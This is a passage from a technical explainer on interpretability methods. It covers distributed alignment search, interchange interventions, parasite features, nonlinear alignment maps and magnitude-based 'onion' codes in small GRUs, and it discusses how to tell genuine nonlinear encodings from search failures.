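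The encoding is still linear, because a rotation separates the plane from the other variables, and replacing the plane's two coordinates transfers the season and nothing else. The circle is only the arrangement of the values within the plane. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, adding dimensions to the subspace never isolates black and white discs.

Language models arrange weekdays and months in circles like this one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), interventions at many points of Mistral's weekday plane imply that the model uses the angle to determine the day. Feucht and colleagues ran DAS on Llama's arithmetic with subspaces of every size from one to eight dimensions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. The largest subspace usually worked best.

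Wu and colleagues point out that the original DAS would need 1,024 separate searches to try every subspace size for an activation with 1,024 dimensions. Their version instead trains a mask that sets how many of the rotated dimensions to swap. Swapping more dimensions is not always better, since swapping all of them is whole-state patching, which also swaps every other variable the activation encodes.

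### Too little data and failed training

Larger subspaces also need more training data. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional activation means setting k × (d − k) independent numbers, which is 4,095 for a single direction in 4,096 dimensions. In Dalton's study of carries, the learned subspaces had 2,137 and 2,102 dimensions, or about 4.2 million independent numbers each, and the search used 1,024 training pairs. It may have overfitted those pairs, which would help explain why the swaps so rarely worked on held-out problems. Dalton kept the best of three training runs, but this guards against an unlucky starting point, not against overfitting.

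Comparing the IIA on training pairs with the IIA on held-out pairs helps to narrow down the cause. If the IIA is high on the training pairs but low on the held-out pairs, this suggests that there was too little data or that the training pairs don't represent the task. For example, if two variables always change together in training, a direction for either one fits the training pairs equally well. If the IIA is low on both sets, the subspace may have been too small, the optimisation may have failed, or there may be no suitable subspace at that site.

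Gradient descent can reach different solutions from different starting points. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a blog post, repeats an experiment by Geiger and colleagues on a version of BERT that judges how two sentences are logically related. Three runs with different random seeds gave IIAs of 0.87, 0.89 and 0.95, while the original paper reported 1.00. The seeds apparently also affected BERT's training, so not all of this variation comes from the search. On one task in *Whose Effect Is It?*, one of three searches on the same network was still far behind the other two after a full pass through the data.

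### The wrong direction or the wrong size

Researchers often take a direction from a probe or from class averages and add some amount of it to the activation. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, show how both choices can go wrong. Earlier work had found that mentioning an early or late hour shifts a model's representation of a weekday slightly towards the day before or after, which suggested that the weekday circle also encodes the time of day. Gupta et al. tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

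The first edit failed because it used the wrong direction, so its failure doesn't show that the model encodes the hour nonlinearly. When the researchers compared activations for different hours, 99.8% of the variation between the hourly averages lay outside the weekday plane. An edit of the same size along a late-minus-early direction outside the plane shifted the predicted hour by one to two hours.

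A network may not respond in proportion to the size of an edit. When the researchers moved an early-layer activation around the weekday circle in equal steps, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. An edit that covers a third of the distance from Monday to Tuesday may therefore barely change the output, even if it is in the correct plane. A full interchange avoids this problem because it inserts the coordinates of a real Tuesday.

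### Activations the network never produces

Real text produced activations in seven clusters around the weekday circle, with almost none between them. An edit that stops between two days creates a state the network does not normally encounter. A swap that replaces only part of a variable, as in the season example, does the same.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r, with one activation at distance r to the right of the centre and another at distance r above it. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. With enough pairs, such swaps produce points outside nearly every shape except a box whose sides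 line up with the swapped coordinates. The researchers also measured departures from the natural activations in three common kinds of intervention, including Wu and colleagues' version of DAS.

These departures are harmless if they don't affect the rest of the network's computation. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the later computation doesn't change. A departure is also harmless if the network uses only the sign of a value and the swap changes its size but not its sign. However, whether a departure is harmless also depends on the researcher's claim, because a change that later layers cancel out may not affect a claim about the output but can still mislead someone studying the steps in between.

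Departures are misleading when they activate a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units that read an activation (a, b, c, d):

u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "class A" if the units add up to more than zero. The researcher tries to turn class B into class A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

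| Activation | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First class B activation after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The edit has the predicted effect, but only through u3, which is zero on every natural input, so the result is not evidence about how the network normally recognises class A. The side effects may also appear only when the context changes. When Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context value to this network, the edited activation led to the third class at context values that would not normally produce it.

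To reduce the problem, they added a second term to the training loss for DAS. For each swap, they collect natural activations that already have the combination of values the swapped activation should have, and average them. The new term penalises the distance and the angle between the swapped activation and this average:

total loss = ε × (difference from the natural average) + DAS loss

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, the researchers trained a rotation with a version of the new term alone, applied only within the variables' subspaces. A standard measure of the distance between the distributions of swapped and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA remained above 99%. The new rotations also worked better on groups of classes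 not used in training.

This last result suggests that some failures on new inputs come from a search that relied on unnatural states. But Grant and colleagues tested transfer only in small artificial settings, and they note that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

### Parasite features

A search can also succeed by connecting two things that the network keeps separate. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that matches verbs to their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but doesn't connect to anything later in the network. The new neuron cannot affect the model's behaviour, yet a linear search can make it look as if gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

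Write the activation as (g, n). Here g is the new neuron, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and n is the direction that controls the verb, which becomes plural when n is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so "man" gives (−1, −1) and "woman" gives (1, −1). Any swap of one coordinate under a linear alignment map has the form

b' = b + (r · (s − b)) w

The map reads the difference between the source s and the base b along r and writes it along w. Suppose r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 2). When "woman" is swapped into "man", the map reads a difference of 2 and adds (2, 4) to the base. The result is (1, 3), and the model produces a plural verb. The search has found a parasite feature, which reads gender from a direction that merely distinguishes the inputs and writes to an unrelated direction that steers the output.

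The rotation in ordinary DAS forces r and w to be the same direction. The best compromise is then (0.71, 0.71), which moves "man" only to (0, 0), so n does not rise above zero. A general linear map can amplify a small difference by whatever factor is required, but a rotation can't. But if the neuron's values were −3 and +3, the same rotation would raise n from −1 to 2. Sutter and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can find parasite features, although a rotation needs the inputs to be further apart relative to the change required in the output.

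They then looked for this in real models, without adding any neurons. They used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation, applies a linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates and swaps one. In Pythia-1B, they trained it on the false hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. The swaps had strong effects on held-out sentences, stronger than those of swaps with a pure rotation. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap with the flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, against 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12, so even an ordinary DAS search can find considerable support for a false hypothesis.

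### A carry that may not be there

The second experiment concerns a hypothesis that researchers took seriously. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the task of finding the carry in two-digit addition. For example, swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, but rotations had failed to isolate the carry. Sutter and colleagues succeeded with a more flexible map, which they trained on 34,400 pairs, over 30 times as many as Dalton used.

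The obvious conclusion would be that the carry is linearly encoded after all and that rotations were too restrictive. Three further tests count against it:

- The researchers moved activations to many points in the learned plane and recorded the answers. Inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. When they did the same for real agreement between subject and verb, each kind of input already lay in the region that produced the matching verb.
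- Deleting the plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Self-repair or a second copy could also explain such a small loss.
- They retrained the map so that swapping the carry would change the answer by some other number from 1 to 9. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number.

The last test is the most convincing. A carry changes a sum by ten, so a method that can just as easily make the carry change the sum by seven provides no evidence that the model uses one. But as Sutter and colleagues note, the model may still represent the carry nonlinearly, and the original failure of the rotations remains unexplained.

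Testing on held-out data did not expose these parasites. In a further test, the map made Llama judge a sentence positive or negative according to whether its topic was food or entertainment. This worked even with nouns and adjectives that were absent from the training data, multiplying the odds of the intended answer by about 37.

### Objectives that reward larger effects

Patching a trained subspace can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, and *Whose Effect Is It?* attributes most of this excess to the training objective. If we divide an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

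Suppose the source differs from the base by Δ = (1, 0), and the output increases along w = (1, 1). Swapping along a direction d of length one changes the output by

(d · Δ)(d · w)

Replacing the whole activation changes the output by Δ · w = 1, and so does swapping along the direction of Δ. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 1.21, because it also moves the activation along the second coordinate, where base and source are identical. If the output increased only along (0, 1), replacing the whole activation would have no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and (0, 1) would still change the output by 0.5. As with a parasite feature, the swap uses a difference along one direction to change the activation along another.

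DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the predicted answer, so it favours directions like these. In the study, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models on the last activation before the output, where whole-state patching is equivalent to replacing the input. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times as large as that of whole-state patching, depending on the model. When they trained directions from the same starting points with a loss that aimed to match the effect of whole-state patching, the median effect was within about 3% of that target.

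They found the same pattern inside six smaller models. DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, and at 4,300 sites it changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most effects at these 4,300 sites were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. DAS still had a larger effect than whole-state patching on new inputs, because a direction can push the output too far on every input.

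Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting each learned effect alongside the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. This comparison works when the predicted answer is the source's own answer. In the carry example, the prediction is 81 and the source's answer is 29, so whole-state patching should fail even if the swap is sound. Whole-state patching can also look too weak when variables have opposing effects. The study included a check for this, using sentences where the subject's noun changed along with its number, and changing the noun had almost no effect of its own.

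Researchers disagree about whether an effect that whole-state patching can't produce is an illusion or a sign of hidden structure in the network, and the comparison doesn't settle this. But it does suggest that a well-trained search is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds, because an objective that exaggerates effects makes false successes more likely.

### Controls for the search

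Before blaming the encoding for a failure, the researcher can rerun the search with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more dimensions until the IIA on held-out pairs stops rising. The researcher should try several random starts at each size and report all the scores.

A positive control tests whether the search can find a variable known to be present. Csordás and colleagues did this with a comparable network. Researchers can also search the same network for a variable it clearly uses, as Sutter and colleagues did with the real agreement between subject and verb. The control variable should have about as many values as the tested one, and the search should use no more training data for it. If the search misses the control variable too, its failure on the tested variable is little evidence that the network has no linear subspace for that variable.

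A negative control tests whether the search can find a variable that is absent. In *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, the best search on the trained BERT model reached an IIA of 0.95. It reached 0.51 with shuffled labels and 0.50, the chance level, with two made-up random variables. On a BERT model with random weights, the search scored between 0.36 and 0.39 with 64, 128 or 256 dimensions. Random networks can produce higher scores, however. On the object-matching task, Geiger and colleagues found that the IIA rose to 0.64 in a random network whose hidden layer was 256 times as wide as its input.

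These negative controls can detect a search that fits anything, but they would probably miss a parasite feature. A parasite feature needs a direction that separates the inputs, and no direction reliably separates inputs by random labels. A stricter control uses a variable that the activations do distinguish and pairs it with an effect it should not have, such as gender changing verb number or a carry changing the result by seven. If the search also succeeds on this control, its success with the original hypothesis is not evidence that the network uses the variable.

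## What positive evidence does a claim of nonlinear encoding need?

A failed linear search, however well controlled, shows only that the interventions tried did not work. A researcher can support a claim of nonlinear encoding by showing that a nonlinear intervention changes the variable as predicted. This is weak evidence on its own, because such an intervention can also succeed when the encoding is linear, as in Othello-GPT, where edits through a nonlinear probe worked even though the network stored the board linearly under different labels. With a flexible enough nonlinear alignment map, interchange interventions can also seem to confirm almost any algorithm in almost any network.

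### Why some map always fits

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some invertible alignment map gives an IIA of 100% for any network and algorithm that solve the same task. The two main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it. Each layer must also have room for the algorithm's variables plus at least one more number, and the set of inputs must be countable, as the set of all finite texts is.

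The small "and" network shows how the proof works. This network doesn't use whether its two inputs are equal, and for some pairs no linear swap of "equal" gives the predicted output. A researcher can still build a nonlinear map that makes every swap succeed:

1. Give the states for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) the labels (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either number in a label identifies the input, so the first number alone determines whether the inputs are equal.
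2. Treat the first number as the variable "equal" and swap it. With (0, 0) as the source and (1, 0) as the base, the result is (1, 3). No input produces this label, so the researcher can choose which activation it stands for.
3. Work out what the equality algorithm predicts, which is true in this case. Assign (1, 3) to an unused activation that makes the network output true, such as h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. Do the same for the other 11 mixed labels.

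The IIA is now 100%, but the map alone implements the equality algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an output. For larger networks, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are always enough unused activations, because all the points in a region around a suitable activation give the same output, and the region contains more points than there are swaps to assign.

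### Untrained networks that pass the test

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps. These were the flexible maps that exceeded 80% on the object-matching task in networks with random weights.

The language models had to complete sentences about two people, as in the name-mover experiments, and the hypothesised variable recorded whether the giver was named first or second. In Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% before any training, even though the two smallest models never learned the task. With linear maps, the IIA in the largest model rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

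Nonlinear maps also failed to distinguish two algorithms in a test where the researchers knew which one each network used. Let P, Q and R record whether each of three pairs of objects matches. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", or equivalently "Q and (P or R)". The researchers trained one network to store "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately in its second layer, and another to store "Q" and "P or R". Linear maps scored about 100% for the algorithm built into each network, and about 75% and 65% for the other algorithm. Nonlinear maps scored close to 100% for both algorithms in both networks.

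### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows maps of unlimited complexity. It doesn't imply that a map with a fixed, simple form will fit, or that a trained map will work on new inputs. Even the flexible maps stayed near chance when the variable was the identity of the first object. They could fit 1,000 training examples with an IIA above 99%, but with 1.28 million examples they stayed below 55% on the training data itself. A nonlinear search, like a linear one, can therefore fail because its maps lack capacity.

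Testing on new inputs exposed some of the false successes. In the main language experiment, the training and test sentences used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names, the IIA was still 100% in the trained 410-million-parameter model but low in the untrained one, probably because the untrained model's map had learned how to handle particular names. The test helped to show which model had learned the task, but it did not show that the encoding was nonlinear, because linear maps also did reasonably well on new names in the trained model.

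Sutter and colleagues describe the resulting choice as a dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the encoding is linear, while one who allows any map can confirm anything, and they know of no principled compromise. A claim about one particular nonlinear code is easier to test, because the researcher can say what form the code takes. The following evidence would support such a claim:

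- The intervention has a fixed form with few adjustable numbers, preferably suggested by something the researcher has observed in the network.
- It works on held-out inputs, including values that did not occur in training.
- It does much better than linear swaps at the same site, and a control shows that the linear search could have succeeded.
- It fails on networks that lack the proposed code, such as untrained networks and networks known to store the variable linearly.
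- It stops working when the researcher removes the part of the formula specific to the proposed code.

A simple form is not enough alone, since even linear maps can find the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues describe.

### Storing tokens by magnitude

The recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied are a good case for these tests. Each network read a sequence of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then had to repeat it. After each output, the network received that token back as its next input. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose gates control how much each new token changes the network's state. They had 48 to 1,024 units.

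The researchers tested three hypotheses about how the state stores a sequence:

- Single tokens: the token at each position has its own linear subspace.
- Token pairs: each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own linear subspace. This would help the network because it could look for a stored pair that begins with the token it has just output, and then output the other token.
- Magnitude: the tokens at all positions share the same directions, and a token's position determines only how strongly the network stores it.

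The idea that the network stores tokens by magnitude came from looking at its gates. In a network with 1,024 units, individual gates closed sharply at different positions, which gave each position its own units. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

For example, suppose there are only two symbols, +1 and −1, and a state consisting of a single number stores two tokens as

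h = first token + 0.4 × second token

| First token | Second token | h |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 |

A network can store two tokens, each +1 or −1, in a single number h that equals the first token plus 0.4 times the second. The sign of h gives the first token. The network outputs this token, receives it back as input and subtracts it from h. This leaves 0.4 times the second token, so the sign now gives the second token. A third token could use the factor 0.16, and so on. Because each factor is less than half the one before, the later tokens together cannot outweigh the current one. Csordás and colleagues built a small model that works this way, and it repeated every validation sequence correctly. They call such codes onion representations because the network has to peel off one token to reach the next.

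No linear swap can change the second token alone, because a single number has no separate subspace for it. A linear probe can't read it reliably either, because no threshold separates the numbers where it is +1 (1.4 and −0.6) from those where it is −1 (0.6 and −1.4). Yet the second token is easy to edit, since subtracting 0.8 always changes it from +1 to −1 and leaves the first token unchanged.

### Three hypotheses, six network sizes

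For the two linear hypotheses, the researchers used a version of DAS that also learns which of the rotated dimensions belong to each position or pair. For the magnitude hypothesis, they changed the token at position j with the formula

h' = h + s ⊙ (new − old)

Here "new" and "old" are vectors that they trained to represent the two tokens, s contains a scale for each unit, and ⊙ means that each unit's scale multiplies its own entry. The scale depends on the position:

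s = gγʲ + βj + b

Each unit has its own g, γ, β and b. The exponential term gγʲ lets the scale shrink with each position, like the factors 0.4 and 0.16 in the example.

An intervention counted as successful only if the network then produced the whole predicted sequence, so random guessing would score close to zero. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Units | Accuracy on the task | Single-token subspaces | Token-pair subspaces | Magnitude |
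|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

At 256 units, linear swaps of token pairs succeeded 97% of the time, but the single-token test gave an IIA of only 0.18. A researcher who had run only the single-token test might have called the encoding nonlinear, when the actual problem was that they had tested the wrong variable. Part of the gap arises because the single-token test swapped about half the positions at once, while the pair test changed one token at a time. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because if swaps at different positions succeed independently, a score of 0.18 means that fewer than half of the individual swaps worked.

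In networks with 48 and 64 units, both linear hypotheses failed almost completely, while the magnitude edit usually worked. The networks with 128 units are harder to classify. They may have scored 0.54 for pairs because they use a mixture of codes, or because the search only partly found the pair subspaces.

### What the architecture rules out

The researchers intervened on the one state vector that carries everything a GRU retains about the sequence. This rules out several of the usual alternatives to nonlinear encoding: untouched token positions, a second copy of the value outside the tested site, and self-repair that draws on the old value from elsewhere.

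The state could contain copies of a token, but DAS could assign all the dimensions that hold them to the same position. The copies would make the search fail only if they shared dimensions with other tokens, which is close to what the magnitude hypothesis proposes.

Timing is also an unlikely explanation, because the tested variables are input tokens that the network has already read. No other part of the network holds the second token at this point, so saying that the network must remove the other token before it can extract the second only describes the magnitude code in different words.

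### Was the variable wrong, or the search?

Even with this architecture, both linear hypotheses may have failed because they used the wrong variable, and a third choice might have succeeded. The weighted sum of all the tokens, which is h in the two-token example, would certainly succeed. But swapping it replaces the entire sequence, so this is as uninformative as swapping the full sum in the GPT-2 addition experiment. A useful alternative would have to let a researcher change one token and predict the rest of the output.

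The researchers checked the search by training GRUs that received blank tokens instead of their own outputs while repeating the sequence. A network can't peel off tokens in the same way without this feedback, so these control networks were more likely to store tokens linearly.

| Network | Single-token subspaces | Token-pair subspaces | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 units, with feedback | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
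| 48 units, without feedback | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 64 units, with feedback | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 64 units, without feedback | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

At 64 units, the pair search worked well on the control networks, so it can find linear subspaces in a state of this size. The single-token search did much worse, but the pair search also tests the single-token hypothesis. If every token had its own linear subspace, the subspaces of two neighbouring tokens would together encode the pair, so swapping pairs would work too. The pair search's failure therefore counts against both linear hypotheses.

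At 48 units, no linear search worked on the control networks, which also did poorly on the task, so the control can't show that the search is adequate at this size. The 48-unit networks probably use the same code as the 64-unit ones, since the magnitude edit works on both, but the direct evidence against a linear encoding is weaker for the 48-unit networks.

Probes support the same conclusion at 64 units. On the networks with feedback, a linear probe for the whole sequence scored 0.01 and a probe with a nonlinear layer scored 0.04. On those without feedback, the two probes scored 0.89 and 0.95. So neither group shows the pattern that usually prompts a claim of nonlinear encoding, in which a general nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails. A probe designed to remove one token at a time scored 0.97.

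### How much does the magnitude edit prove?

The magnitude edit is simple. At 48 units, its 30 token vectors and four scaling vectors contain 34 × 48 = 1,632 adjustable numbers, while a separate vector for each of the 270 combinations of token and position would need 12,960. A rotation of 48 dimensions has 1,128 independent numbers, so the edit is not much more flexible than the linear search it outperformed. To work well, the edit must also learn how the scale changes with position. Accuracy reached only 21% when the researchers prevented this by fixing γ and β at 1.

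The edit had one advantage over DAS, because the researchers specified which token to remove and which to insert, while a swap has to take both values from the activations. They address this by showing that a swap based on their special probe would produce the same edit whenever the probe decodes the tokens correctly, which it usually does at 64 units.

A greater weakness is that the edit also works on large networks, where linear swaps succeed. With 1,024 units, the edit scored 0.94 and single-token swaps scored 1.00. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the scales can imitate the way large networks close their gates, because each unit can have a different rate of decay. More generally, if a network adds a fixed vector for each token at each position, a researcher can replace a token by subtracting one vector and adding another, whether or not the positions have separate subspaces. The edit's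 success alone therefore doesn't rule out a linear encoding.

The evidence at 64 units is strong because linear swaps worked poorly and the magnitude edit worked well in networks with feedback, while the results were nearly the opposite in networks without it. An all-purpose nonlinear map would probably have worked on both.

### Is a sum of vectors really nonlinear?

One could object that storage by magnitude is linear after all, because the state is a sum of vectors and adding a vector edits it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make a distinction that helps here. A set of features has a linear representation if the activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

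activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each z is the value of a feature and each a is its vector. The features are also linearly accessible if a linear probe can recover every z with a small error. Researchers often treat these two properties as equivalent, but the two-token example is a weighted sum with the fixed factors 1 and 0.4, and no linear probe can recover its second token.

Garg and colleagues also show that linear decoding needs more dimensions than nonlinear decoding. If at most k of m possible features are present at once, a nonlinear decoder needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. A linear one needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), which grows much faster with k. Lack of room for a linear code may be part of why small GRUs use magnitude. Csordás and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that a separate direction for every combination of token and position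 would require about 300 directions, while the magnitude code needs only 30. But lack of room can't be the whole reason, because the 64-unit networks without feedback stored the sequences almost linearly and repeated them perfectly. Feedback makes peeling possible, and this solution may then be easier to learn.

Whether the magnitude code counts as linear depends on the definition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Swaps need a subspace that isolates the variable, and the magnitude code has none. The code also fails a broader definition by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, which Sutter and colleagues summarise. That definition allows features with several dimensions but requires them to behave linearly under addition and scaling.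 In the magnitude code, multiplying a token's vector by 0.4 moves the token to the next position instead of making it weaker.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) accepts the GRU study as a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis. It also argues that a claim about linearity is well defined only for a particular model, location, feature and dataset. The GRUs, for example, were trained on the same task but stored tokens differently depending on their size and on whether they received their own outputs.

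### Curves in language models

The best-known candidates for nonlinear encoding in language models are curves. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists circles for weekdays and months, and spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table. These cases contradict the idea that every feature lies along a single line. Like the circle of seasons, though, they don't show that linear swaps must fail.

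Suppose a model stores the number n as the point

(cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), n/100)

As n increases, this point moves along a spiral. The first two coordinates depend only on the last digit, and the third gives the number's overall size. If the model keeps other variables out of these three dimensions, swapping all three coordinates transfers only the number, so the encoding is linear for the purpose of swaps.

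The GRU code is different because several variables share the same directions, so swapping a larger subspace doesn't help. The first test of a proposed curved code is therefore to swap the whole subspace that contains the curve and check whether other variables stay the same. If they do, the curve's shape may help explain how the model computes with the variable, but it isn't evidence of a nonlinear encoding.

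### Other candidates in language models

Some of the evidence comes only from probes. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a nonlinear probe for grammatical structure did better than a linear one with the same number of parameters. Matching the parameters makes it less likely that size explains the result, but the nonlinear probe may still have computed the structure itself. An intervention based on that probe would be better evidence, especially if it passed the controls used with the GRUs.

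To support a claim of nonlinear encoding, researchers would need to show that a nonlinear edit works and that the best linear intervention fails in the same model, at the same site and on the same prompts. A successful nonlinear edit alone doesn't rule out a linear representation. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* used a nonlinear edit to change how readily a model refused requests, but Lee and colleagues list refusal among the features with linear representations in two other language models.

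Lee and colleagues also report a failed search without calling the result nonlinear. Their survey describes work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which researchers found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital. For rarer combinations, such as a company and its chief executive, Lee and colleagues write only that the researchers found no representation. This is the right description because the models may have learned these relations less well or may represent them at a different site.

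The carry in Llama-3.1-8B may be encoded nonlinearly, but the evidence so far is only negative, since rotations failed and the more flexible linear map found a parasite feature. A positive case would require a specific proposal, for example that the model stores the carry and the digit along the same direction at different scales. Researchers could then test whether an edit based on this proposal changes the carry, leaves the digit intact and works on new sums. They should also check that the same edit can't make the carry change the answer by seven.

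Csordás and colleagues suspect that magnitude codes could also occur in transformers, but they did not test this. Language models store very many features in a small residual stream, and they receive their own outputs as input, as the GRUs did. But a transformer can also attend to earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a whole sequence into one activation. Researchers may be more likely to find magnitude codes in a task that forces the model to compress several items into a single token position. They could then prevent later tokens from attending to the original items, and compare linear swaps with a magnitude edit at that position.
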